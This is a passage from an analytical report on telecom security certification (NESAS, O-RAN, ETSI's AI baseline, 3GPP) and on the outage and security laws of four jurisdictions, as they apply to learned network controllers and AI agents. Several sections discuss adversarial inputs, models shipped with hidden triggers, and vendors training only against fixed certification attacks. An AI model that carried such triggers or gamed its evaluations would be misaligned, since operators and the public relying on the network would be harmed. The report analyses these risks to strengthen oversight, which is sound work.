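The Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS) is the main scheme for mobile equipment. It comes from the GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, and 3GPP writes most of its tests. The current framework, GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2025), begins with an audit. The vendor describes how it designs, builds, tests and updates its products, and declares that these processes meet the GSMA's requirements. Independent auditors check the documents and normally visit the vendor, which fails if it misses any requirement.

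The vendor then chooses an authorised laboratory and gives it access to a product. The laboratory looks for evidence that the vendor followed its audited processes when building the product. It also runs 3GPP's security tests, which come from a general catalogue, TS 33.117, and from a security assurance specification for each type of network function. The laboratory sends its report to the vendor, and an operator can ask the vendor for a copy.

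A NESAS pass means that one release of a product met the tests and came from audited processes. The GSMA says NESAS does not certify vendors or products. National authorities can add a certificate, as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security does, according to *Telecommunication Industry*, a page by atsec, which is both a NESAS auditor and a test laboratory. The GSMA acknowledges that no evaluation can guarantee the absence of backdoors. NESAS also does not cover the security of interworking between different equipment or of the network from end to end.

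Vendors join NESAS voluntarily, according to TelecomDrive, a trade news site, but the scheme is active. The security company NCC Group (2026) renewed its status as a NESAS auditor in June 2026, and 3GPP keeps revising the tests, most recently those in ETSI's *5G Security Assurance Specification (SCAS); Access and Mobility management Function (AMF)* (2026).

### The test for network analytics

The network data analytics function (NWDAF), which supplies predictions to the rest of the core, has its own assurance specification, TS 33.521. The Release 18 edition, ETSI's *5G Security Assurance Specification (SCAS); Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF)* (2024), has only one test case of its own, called TC_DATA_MASKING:

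1. The tester reads the vendor's instructions for creating an account that can see the analytics.
2. The tester creates the account and retrieves results from the NWDAF.
3. The product passes if the account does not reveal a customer's permanent identifier.

This test protects privacy but doesn't check accuracy, so a network data analytics function (NWDAF) that wrongly reported every electricity meter in the country as abnormal would pass as long as it hid the identifiers. 3GPP has since issued a Release 19 edition of the specification.

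The Release 18 edition also applies the general catalogue's fuzz tests to the NWDAF's interface. In a fuzz test, the laboratory sends malformed messages, such as text where a number belongs, and watches for a crash. Salim and Lin found such a fault in the reference RIC they tested, part of which crashed when it received a message out of sequence. However, an attacker who wants to mislead a model sends well-formed messages with false values, which fuzz tests do not cover.

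### The tests for management systems

Energy-saving systems like Entel Peru's run in the operator's management system. ETSI's *Security assurance specification for the Management Function (MnF)* (2024), the European edition of TS 33.526, covers this type of product but adds no test cases to the general catalogue, and it marks several requirements as not applicable. Its headings cover passwords, access rights, logs, the integrity of software packages, overload, web server set-up and robustness against unexpected input. The last of these concerns input with the wrong format or length, not altered measurements.

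Some of these tests are relevant to failures described earlier. The authorisation test can address a threat that 3GPP calls an "over-privileged data process". It can show that a product supports read-only access for a diagnostic agent's account, though the operator still has to set the account up that way. The overload tests show how one product copes with too much traffic, but they can't show whether the remaining nodes in a network could carry the load of those that failed, which was the problem at Telstra.

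### Open RAN certificates and badges

3GPP writes assurance specifications for its own network functions, which don't include the RIC or its apps. The O-RAN ALLIANCE sets the security requirements for the RIC and its apps. For the onboarding and access controls covered earlier, Gajjar and colleagues cite REQ-SEC-XAPP-3 and REQ-SEC-NEAR-RT-1 for xApps, and REQ-SEC-NonRTRIC-7 and REQ-SEC-NonRTRIC-8 for rApps. None of the requirements they cite concerns the quality of an app's decisions, though the alliance's other specifications could include a test of it.

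Testing takes place in Open Test and Integration Centres (OTICs), laboratories that the alliance approves. According to Sultana and colleagues, the centres test products from several vendors on real hardware and software, and their results should serve as benchmarks for interoperability and performance. The alliance gives a certificate to a single product that conforms to an interface specification, an interoperability badge to products that work together across an interface, and an end-to-end badge to a complete system.

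A certificate for the E2 interface would show that a base station can interpret a control command, but not that the command was sensible. An end-to-end test can reveal more if the system includes a RIC with an app running, because testers can then observe how the app affects service. The results cover only the traffic, cells and other apps in the laboratory's set-up.

Sultana and colleagues ran two conflicting xApps in an OTIC, which shows that these centres can test apps together, although the trial was research and not part of certification. Its 20 runs produced at most seven minutes of data each, or 140 minutes in total. At that rate, testing all 4,950 pairs among 100 apps would take about 16 months of continuous measurement and would still cover only one traffic pattern. A centre could realistically test only the combinations that an operator plans to use, and these differ between operators.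 The alliance has published a technical report on conflicts in the near-real-time RIC, but Sultana and colleagues point out that it does not validate its proposed solutions in realistic deployments.

### The planned EU scheme

The European Commission has asked ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to prepare a certification scheme for 5G networks. In its call for experts to join a working group, ENISA said the scheme would cover only a part of the 5G ecosystem, which the member states had selected. Operators can't use the scheme yet. In July 2026, the latest items on ENISA's certification news page were about digital identity wallets, managed security services and the EU's general scheme for IT products, and none were about 5G.

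If ENISA finishes the scheme, every member state will recognise its certificates. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity certification framework* provides for three levels of assurance: basic, substantial and high. The level should reflect how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do. That could justify stricter tests for a controller that runs thousands of cells than for one that advises an engineer.

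However, the scheme's tests would probably resemble today's. According to ENISA's *Securing EU's Vision on 5G*, the scheme will draw on existing certification schemes, and GSMA (2023) had already adjusted NESAS after checking it against EU certification law. If the scheme adopted NESAS's tests unchanged, it would have the same gaps.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). Under the draft, certification would stay voluntary unless EU or national law made it mandatory, and it would address only technical risks, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026). A badly chosen reward is arguably a technical risk, but the debate has been about other matters, such as whether cloud certification should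 extend beyond technical criteria.

### ETSI's baseline for AI

ETSI's standard for AI systems comes closest to covering the behaviour of a learned controller. It began in April 2025 as a technical specification with 13 principles and 72 provisions (ETSI, 2025). A revised version became European standard EN 304 223 in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) covers AI in any industry, including systems with deep neural networks. In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

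| Behaviour | Closest provision | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | 5.1.2-2 | Developers and operators shall make systems that withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs |
| Quality of the objective | None | |
| Behaviour beside other apps | 5.1.2-6 | They shall limit the system's permissions on other systems to what it needs |
| Retraining | 5.4.1-2 | Developers should treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests |
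| Drift over time | 5.4.2-4 | Operators and developers should monitor performance for sudden or gradual changes |

The standard contains no test cases. A companion document, TS 104 216, gives guidance on assessing systems against the provisions. The standard requires developers to test a system before release and operators to test it before deployment, but it only recommends using independent testers.

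Provision 5.1.2-2 has no test case, so it does not specify how large an attack a system has to withstand. The jamming detector described earlier coped with very small changes but not larger ones, so its vendor could claim to meet the provision even though an attacker could still defeat the detector.

The standard doesn't define a "major" update either. A controller that adjusts itself slightly every night might never have one, although after a year it could behave quite differently from the version the developer tested. Another provision partly covers this case. It requires developers, operators and those who control the data to repeat their data checks when they revise a model through continuous learning. These checks may catch corrupted data, but a controller can also learn a bad policy from correct data if its reward is wrong.

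Compliance with the standard is voluntary. The Estonian national edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation connected to it.

### How 3GPP manages models

3GPP's TS 28.105 lets an operator's management system oversee the training, testing and use of machine-learning models. It is not a certification scheme, and no outside laboratory takes part. The vendor's or operator's software runs a model on test data and reports a performance score, and the operator decides whether the score is good enough.

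This is useful for a forecasting model, because the software can compare its predictions with the recorded load. Like any test on recorded data, it is less useful for a controller that chooses actions. If the test data contain only unaltered measurements, the score also doesn't show how the model handles altered ones. The specification allows operators to test robustness by including altered inputs in the test data, but doesn't require it.

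In draft definitions for this work, 3GPP treats retraining as producing a new version of the model that has the same types of input and output but may have different internal parameters. An interface test would therefore give the same result before and after retraining, even if the controller had started switching off the only cell in a village.

3GPP's security studies of machine learning concentrate on who may use or copy a model. *TR 33.738* (2023) covers the exchange of analytics data between operators, the choice of participants in joint training, and the storage and sharing of models. The key issues in *TR 33.786* (2026) are authorisation and secure access to models. These controls would make it harder to steal a model and train attacks against it, but they would not help against a purchased model that already contains a hidden trigger, because the vendor is authorised to supply it.

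### Why a pass goes out of date

A NESAS evaluation covers one release of a product. Atsec's list of its evaluations shows how specific this is:

| Date | Product | Release |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Huawei iMaster MAE (management system) | V100R024C10SPC010_ARM |
| July 2025 | Nokia MantaRay NM (management system) | 25R1-NM with PP1519 |
| July 2025 | Ericsson gNodeB (5G base station) | 25.Q1 |
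| May 2026 | Huawei iMaster MAE | V100R026C10SPC100 |

The GSMA's framework calls for a new evaluation with each new release. This works for ordinary software, which stays the same until the vendor changes it, but a learned controller can change without a new release. Entel Peru's system, for example, adjusts its load threshold once a day. A similar system could have changed its threshold more than 800 times between atsec's two evaluations of iMaster MAE. Counting every adjustment as a release would require daily evaluations, while counting none would leave the evaluation report describing outdated settings.

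Local data and settings cause the same problem on the first day. Suppose two operators buy the same release with the same report. One trains the controller on a dense city and gives download speed half the weight in the score. The other trains it on farmland and forbids it to switch off any cell that is someone's only coverage. The two controllers will make different decisions in the same situation. The laboratory has tested neither of them, because it tested the software before either operator had added any data.

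A laboratory could freeze a trained model, attack it with altered inputs and publish its accuracy, but the result would apply only to that model. If the laboratory always used the same attacks, vendors would also have an incentive to train only against those, which can leave a model vulnerable to others, a known weakness of adversarial training.

### Whether this is the schemes' job

The GSMA and 3GPP designed their schemes to check security, and the O-RAN ALLIANCE designed its certificates and badges mainly to check interoperability, so it would be unfair to call them failures for not testing other things. The GSMA makes the operator responsible for network design, operating procedures and the maintenance of deployed equipment, and intends NESAS for use alongside other safeguards. 3GPP's *Catalogue of security requirements and related test cases for virtualized network product* likewise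 excludes security in operation and deployment from its tests, which a laboratory may run in a simulated environment. According to 3GPP's *Security functional requirements and related test cases*, the test cases in its general catalogue are not an exhaustive set that would prove conformance with every security procedure.

Certification is also economical because one evaluation can serve every customer. This saves each operator from repeating the same tests and vendors from hosting dozens of audits. Tests that depended on each operator's own data and combination of apps would lose most of that saving.

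This defence is convincing for objectives and conflicts, because only the operator knows whether it would rather save power or keep 10 customers connected, and which apps it will run together. The operator also has the live network and the KPIs, so it is in the best position to test performance.

Leaving altered inputs and hidden triggers out of certification is much harder to justify, because these are attacks. ETSI's baseline treats resistance to adversarial inputs as part of cybersecurity, yet the assurance specifications for the NWDAF and for management systems include no test for it. Operators are also badly placed to do this testing, because an operator that buys a finished model often sees only its inputs and outputs, while the vendor can examine the model and its training data. TM Forum's autonomy-level validation doesn't fill the gap either, since it grades how much of the work software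 does without people.

Relying on operators for the rest of the testing also assumes that they do it. In the outages described earlier, operators skipped checks or did them poorly, including some they had required of themselves.

A laboratory could also test the fixed software around a changing model, without having to certify the model itself. For example, it could set a limit of 3 dB on handover offsets, feed the controller false load figures, retrain it on corrupted data, and confirm that no command above 3 dB reached a base station. It could then cut the management link after a change and check that the equipment returned to its earlier configuration. These results would hold for any model the operator trained later, as long as the limit and the rollback software stayed the same. They would not show whether 3 dB is a sensible limit, because that depends on the operator's cells.

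Auditors could examine the retraining procedure rather than each new model. NESAS already audits how a vendor develops and updates its products, so the GSMA could add requirements on training data, on robustness tests after each retraining, and on keeping an earlier version to restore. These audits would cover models that the vendor retrains, but not models that retrain in the operator's network, which are the operator's responsibility under NESAS.

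The GSMA can add such tests to NESAS through new assurance specifications. Standards bodies other than 3GPP may write these, so the O-RAN ALLIANCE could propose one for the RIC. 3GPP already amends its specifications in response to comments from the NESAS group. *Update to NRF SCAS living doc according to NESASG feedback*, from January 2026, is one example, though that change was only editorial. Adding a test of hard limits or rollback would be a larger step, and vendors and operators would first have to agree on which limits every learned controller must have.

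## What the law requires of operators, and which failures it would catch

Certification of telecom equipment is mostly voluntary, so whether an operator must restrict a learned controller, test it or report its mistakes depends largely on the law. Mobile operators in the EU, the UK, the US and Australia all have legal duties on security or outages, but lawmakers wrote most of them with intruders, broken equipment and careless maintenance in mind. The table compares the four jurisdictions on three points. A reliability standard here means a binding figure, such as the share of the time that service must work.

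| | Duties before any harm | Reliability standard for mobile service | Must an outage report state that automated software made the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Risk management under NIS2. AI Act duties from December 2027, for high-risk systems only | None | No, only the likely root cause |
| UK | Risk management, with detailed regulations and a code of practice | None, only guidance on network design | No |
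| US | For parts of the 911 network | None | No, only the causes |
| Australia | Mainly for emergency calls | Proposed in September 2026 | No |

### EU: security duties that also cover mistakes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), usually called NIS2, sets the main security duties for network operators. Each member state turns it into national law and may set stricter rules. Although NIS2 is a cybersecurity law, it covers accidents as well as attacks. It requires operators to take an "all-hazards approach" and defines an incident as any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. A controller that takes cells off the air by mistake can therefore cause an incident.

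Operators must at least have policies on risk analysis, access control and the security of their suppliers, plan for backup and recovery, and check whether their measures work. Senior managers must approve the measures, and member states must be able to hold the managers liable for breaches. The directive doesn't mention testing automated changes, so it doesn't specify how much testing an offset controller needs. It required the Commission to write detailed technical rules for cloud, domain-name and several other digital services by October 2024, but only allowed it to do so for telecom operators.

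Operators must report an incident that has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or considerable damage. They send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report a month after that. In the early warning, they state whether they suspect a malicious act. In the final report, they give "the type of threat or root cause" that probably triggered the incident. If an agent set the wrong offset on 5,000 cells, the operator could truthfully give the cause as "configuration error" without mentioning the agent.

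The public learns even less, because national authorities send summaries to ENISA, which publishes them in anonymised and aggregated form, according to its *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (2025). ENISA's *Annual Report Telecom Security Incidents 2018* (2019) attributes a fifth of that year's incidents to faulty software changes and updates, the second most common cause. A learned controller's mistake could be counted under that heading, where nobody could tell it from an ordinary bug. The statistics also cover only the largest incidents, according to ENISA's *Telecom Services Security Incidents 2019* (2020).

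NIS2's "near miss" category, which covers events that could have compromised a service but didn't, would suit learned controllers well. The national summaries sent to ENISA every three months include the near misses that operators report. Records like Entel Peru's log of withheld changes would fit this category. Reporting near misses is voluntary, though, and operators have little reason to report faulty changes that their controllers proposed.

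### Would a cell-tuning app count as a safety component?

The EU's AI Act could do much more, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, train it on suitable data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Article 15 also requires resilience against poisoned training data and inputs altered to mislead the model. These requirements are close to the tests that the telecom certification schemes lack.

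One high-risk category is AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, which includes public mobile networks. The duties for this category were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated that month).

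The Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. A new paragraph excludes systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation, where these have nothing to do with safety. The next paragraph overrides this exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

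An rApp that switches cells off to save electricity is meant to lower the power bill, so it doesn't qualify by its purpose. But if it switches off the only cell in a village, nobody there can phone for an ambulance, and the Optus outage is evidence that people can die when emergency calls fail. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* stresses that the test by consequences can cover systems that seem to have nothing to do with safety. The Act's *Recital 55*, reproduced by DATUREX, also refers to risks to life and health at large scale and to disruption of ordinary social and economic activity. On the wording alone, there is a reasonable case that the rApp qualifies.

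The European Commission has so far taken a much narrower view. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) require a safety component in critical infrastructure to directly protect the physical integrity of that infrastructure, where a failure would lead to physical harm or damage. For digital infrastructure, the guidelines give the example of software that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Their counter-examples include AI that optimises the network, predicts its load or manages trouble tickets. That would exclude the load-balancing app, the traffic forecaster and probably much of what the fault-handling agents do.

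The Commission's examples from other sectors are less consistent. The draft treats software that controls traffic lights as high-risk, partly because a malfunction could cause gridlock that delays ambulances, but excludes a traffic-analysis system that provides insights without directly triggering changes. A cell-tuning app is more like the traffic-light software, because it changes settings itself and a bad change can keep people from calling an ambulance. But the Commission's online help page *Critical Infrastructure* excludes software that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid, even though its errors could affect the supply, because the link to any harm isn't direct. That reasoning could also exclude the cell-tuning app, since the harm from a failed emergency call is indirect too, as the network doesn't cause the medical emergency.

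Most cell-tuning apps therefore probably fall outside the category. The controllers most likely to qualify are those that route emergency calls or restore coverage after a mast fails, because they are partly meant to protect callers, but the draft requires protecting physical infrastructure, which even these don't do. This could change, because the draft dates from May 2026, two months before the Omnibus became law, and Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expects the final version before the duties apply.

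An app that did qualify could still escape the duties:

- The Commission's draft counts a system as high-risk only if the operator using it is one that a member state has designated as a critical entity under a separate law. The same app would be high-risk at one operator and not at another.
- Systems in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). A controller installed in 2026 could retrain every night for years, and the operator could argue that its design was still the same.
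- AI built into a base station could be high-risk under the separate rules for regulated products, which include radio equipment. The Omnibus closes that path for products that need outside testing only because of risks to radio spectrum or electromagnetic interference.

Under the draft, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, so a provider can't make a high-risk system low-risk by adding a person to approve its decisions. The draft also treats several linked AI agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so an operator couldn't avoid the rules by splitting diagnosis, planning and execution between three agents.

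### UK: two people for a significant change

The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 added new security duties to the Communications Act 2003. Its central term, "security compromise", covers anything that compromises the availability, performance or functionality of a network, whether deliberate or not. Providers must take appropriate and proportionate measures to identify and reduce the risks of such compromises and to prepare for them. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a provider up to 10 per cent of its turnover.

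The Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022 are more specific. Two of their requirements matter a good deal for learned controllers, and both apply to security critical functions, meaning those likely to have a material impact on the whole network or a material part of it. Before anyone makes a significant or manual change to such a function, one authorised person must propose it and another must approve it. Providers must also make changes to these functions through automated functions where reasonably practicable. This preference for automation makes sense as a defence against intruders, because software that makes only approved changes is harder to misuse than an engineer's stolen password.

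The two rules fit a core router quite well. An agent could carry out a significant change, but two people would have to propose and approve it, and another agent couldn't replace either of them. The rules fit the radio network less well. One handover offset on one cell is neither critical nor significant. An agent that changes the offset on 5,000 cells affects a material part of the network, but each change is trivial. The regulations don't settle whether these changes add up to one significant change, so an operator who wants to avoid the approvals could treat them as separate.

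The government's code of practice, first issued in December 2022, gives detailed technical measures and sets the earliest deadlines for the largest operators. It mainly aims to protect management systems and supply chains against attackers. Ofcom must take the code into account, but an operator may meet its legal duties in another way. For failures that attackers don't cause, Ofcom's *Network and Service Resilience Guidance* (2024) recommends that operators avoid single points of failure, build in automatic failover at key points, and give staff suitable processes, tools and training. Following this advice should expose weaknesses such as Telstra's dependence on one clock. The guidance doesn't set an acceptable level of downtime.

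Providers must tell Ofcom as soon as reasonably practicable about any compromise with a significant effect. Whether the effect is significant depends on how long it lasted, how many people and how large an area it affected, and how much it disrupted people's activities. Providers must also report an intrusion that has not yet done harm if it puts someone in a position to cause a significant compromise later. An operator that found a malicious xApp with write access to the shared data layer would probably have to report it, even if the app had not yet altered any data. The Act doesn't require reports to identify the software that made a change.

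### US: reports after the fact

US rules for mobile networks mostly apply after an outage has happened. Part 4 of the FCC's rules requires a wireless operator to report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes (the number of users multiplied by the minutes without service). A half-hour outage affecting 30,000 people meets this threshold. The operator must notify the FCC within two hours of discovering the outage, file an initial report within 72 hours and file a final report, which gives the causes, within 30 days. The FCC presumes the reports to be confidential. The rules don't require the operator to state whether a person, a script or a learned model made the change that caused the outage.

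The law requires preventive measures for one part of the system, the delivery of 911 calls. Companies that deliver these calls to emergency call centres must certify each year that they have taken reasonable measures on circuit diversity, backup power and network monitoring. Mobile operators do not have to provide a comparable certificate for their radio networks, and no federal rule sets a figure for how reliable mobile service must be. The practices the FCC listed after the AT&T outage are recommendations.

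Verizon's outage of January 2026 shows how little the public may learn under this system. Two days later, the chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security, Garbarino (2026), complained in a letter to Verizon's chief executive that the company had not sufficiently explained the cause, and requested a briefing within a week. The letter cites more than 2.3 million outage reports. The FCC invited public comments on the outage's effects until 16 March, asking, among other things, whether customers and emergency call centres received timely warnings and whether anybody was harmed.

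None of the FCC's questions were about what triggered the outage, which is reasonable because customers and hospitals know whether their calls failed but can't know what happened inside Verizon's core. The FCC can get the cause from the company, and it published a detailed account in AT&T's case. Until it does so for Verizon, the public has only the company's brief explanation.

### Australia: rules written after each outage

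Australia has tightened its rules repeatedly since a nationwide Optus outage in November 2023. The regulator, ACMA, introduced an industry standard that requires operators to tell customers about major outages. An outage is major if it affects at least 100,000 services, or a whole state or territory, and is likely to last more than an hour. Lower thresholds apply in regional and remote areas. ACMA also strengthened the rules for Triple Zero, the emergency number. If a mobile site loses its connection to the core, the operator must make it stop transmitting so that phones look for another network. This rule applies before harm occurs, and it addresses the problem that left many Rogers customers unable to call for help.

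The Telstra outage led to another round of investigations, by a Senate inquiry, ACMA, the government's Triple Zero custodian and Telstra itself, according to Telecompaper's *Telstra faces multiple investigations after nationwide outage*. The Senate committee had already spent most of a year on earlier failures. Its final report in September 2026 covered eight of them since 2018, according to Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra's hands* (2026). The committee recommended mandatory reliability and performance standards with substantial civil penalties, automatic compensation for customers, and roaming onto competitors' networks when a customer's own is down. It also criticised ACMA's slow investigations and weak powers to obtain information.

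Consumer groups had asked for much the same. In *Telstra outage sparks call for enforceable reliability standards* (Davis, 2026), Carol Bennett of the consumer network ACCAN argues that government should set clear requirements before the next avoidable outage. Usually, each rule addresses the last failure. These proposals were not yet law when the committee reported, and the major parties disagree about compensation, according to iTnews' *Aussie mobile telcos face 'automatic' customer compensation for outages*. Days before the report came out, a 76-minute Optus outage in three states disrupted some emergency calls, and the government promised to strengthen the networks (CNA's *Australia vows to bolster resilience of telco networks after Singtel-owned Optus outage*, 2026).

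A reliability standard would probably catch large failures, but it could miss small, concentrated ones if it measures only average service across the network. Suppose an operator with 10 million customers runs an energy-saving controller that cuts off 10 people at each of 1,000 sites for five hours a night. That is 50,000 lost user-hours out of 240 million a day, so the average customer has service 99.98 per cent of the time and the operator easily passes a 99.9 per cent standard. The 10,000 people affected have service 79 per cent of the time. A minimum for each cell or area would catch this, and a coverage obligation might too. In October 2026 Australia passed a law that will require the three national operators to provide basic outdoor voice and text coverage (Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Ensuring better mobile coverage for all Australians* (2026)). Whether it would catch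 these outages depends on whether the regulator checks coverage hour by hour or accepts a map that includes masts switched off at night.

### Four failures under the rules

The next table shows how the laws and the certification schemes apply to four failures from earlier sections. In the first, a malicious app falsifies load figures, and capacity cells switch off at the busy hour. In the second, a system rewarded for saving energy cuts off a few people at the edge of coverage. In the third, two apps keep reversing each other's changes to a handover offset. In the fourth, an agent makes a wrong change that spreads through the network.

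The verdicts are judgements, and they assume that the operator does only what each text specifically requires. A general duty to manage risk counts as catching a failure only if the text also specifies a control that would stop it. The Australian column covers only the outage rules, but large carriers there also have duties under a separate law on the security of critical infrastructure.

| Failure | Certification schemes | EU | UK | US | Australia |
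|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered input switches cells off | Missed: no test uses false but well-formed data | Caught before deployment, if access rules deny the app write permission | Caught before deployment, on the same condition | Found only after harm, if many cells go off | Found only after harm, if many cells go off |
| Reward drops edge users | Missed: no test examines the objective | Missed: too few people for a "significant" incident | Missed: in scope, but the effect is too small to report | Missed: far below 900,000 user-minutes | Missed: too few services |
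| Two apps oscillate | Missed, unless a laboratory happens to test that pair | Missed: poor service, but rarely severe disruption | Missed: performance is in scope, but no required control looks for this | Missed: most calls still connect | Missed: most calls still connect |
| Agent's bad change spreads | Missed: no scheme tests the agent in the operator's network | Found only after harm: early warning within 24 hours | Caught before deployment, if the change counts as significant and the reviewer sees the error | Found only after harm: notice within two hours | Found only after harm: operator must inform customers |

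No entry is marked "caught in operation" because none of these laws requires an operator to compare service before and after each automated change, or to be able to reverse the change. Good monitoring, such as Entel Peru's daily check, would catch some of these failures while the controller was running, but it would be voluntary.

The law might not catch every case of altered inputs, because access rules don't stop a partner company from reporting false figures for its own cells. Treating the cell-tuning app as high-risk under the AI Act would make the biggest difference here, because its provider would then have to design it to withstand misleading inputs from any source. High-risk status would also help users at the edge of coverage a little, because the provider would have to analyse foreseeable risks to health and safety, including the risk of losing the only cell within reach.

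Only the UK rule for the agent might stop a change before it spreads, and it relies on a reviewer, a safeguard that failed at Optus. The rule would at least require a person to check a change of clock or core router. But if an agent copies a wrong offset to thousands of cells in under two minutes, a person would check the batch first only if the operator had already decided that such batches need approval.

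### Harm too small and too slow to report

Edge users are the hardest case for any law based on outages. Ten people who lose service from midnight to 5 a.m. lose 3,000 user-minutes a night, a third of one per cent of the US threshold. Over a year this adds up to 1,095,000 user-minutes, which is more than the threshold, but each night is a separate event. For a dead site, the FCC counts the operator's average number of users per site instead of the people actually cut off. With an average of 1,000, each night would count as 300,000 user-minutes, still only a third of the threshold.

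An operator could reach the threshold by adding sites together. At 3,000 user-minutes each, 300 sites on the same night would be enough. But the operator would first have to see them as one event, and nothing in its data suggests an outage, because the controller put the cells to sleep as planned and no alarm went off. An operator could also argue in good faith that a planned sleep isn't a network failure.

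The law could require operators to publish, for each area, the share of hours in which a phone could reach any network, measured with test phones or from what customers' phones report after reconnecting. A controller that repeatedly cut off the same village would show up in those figures even though no single night counted as an outage. This would be more useful than lowering the reporting thresholds, which is probably a poor remedy because it would bury regulators in reports of individual masts that lost power or had a cable cut, and would still depend on the operator noticing the failure.

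Regulators would learn much more about larger failures from a small addition to the existing reports. The form could record what made the change that started the incident (a person, a fixed script, a learned controller or an agent) and whether a person approved it. Operators already log most of this. The main objection is that operators could face more blame, since "learned controller" may draw more attention than "configuration error" for the same mistake. NIS2 weakens this objection by providing that the mere act of notification doesn't increase an operator's liability, though the report would still be embarrassing. Without this information, nobody can work out whether learned controllers cause more or fewer serious outages than the engineers they replace.
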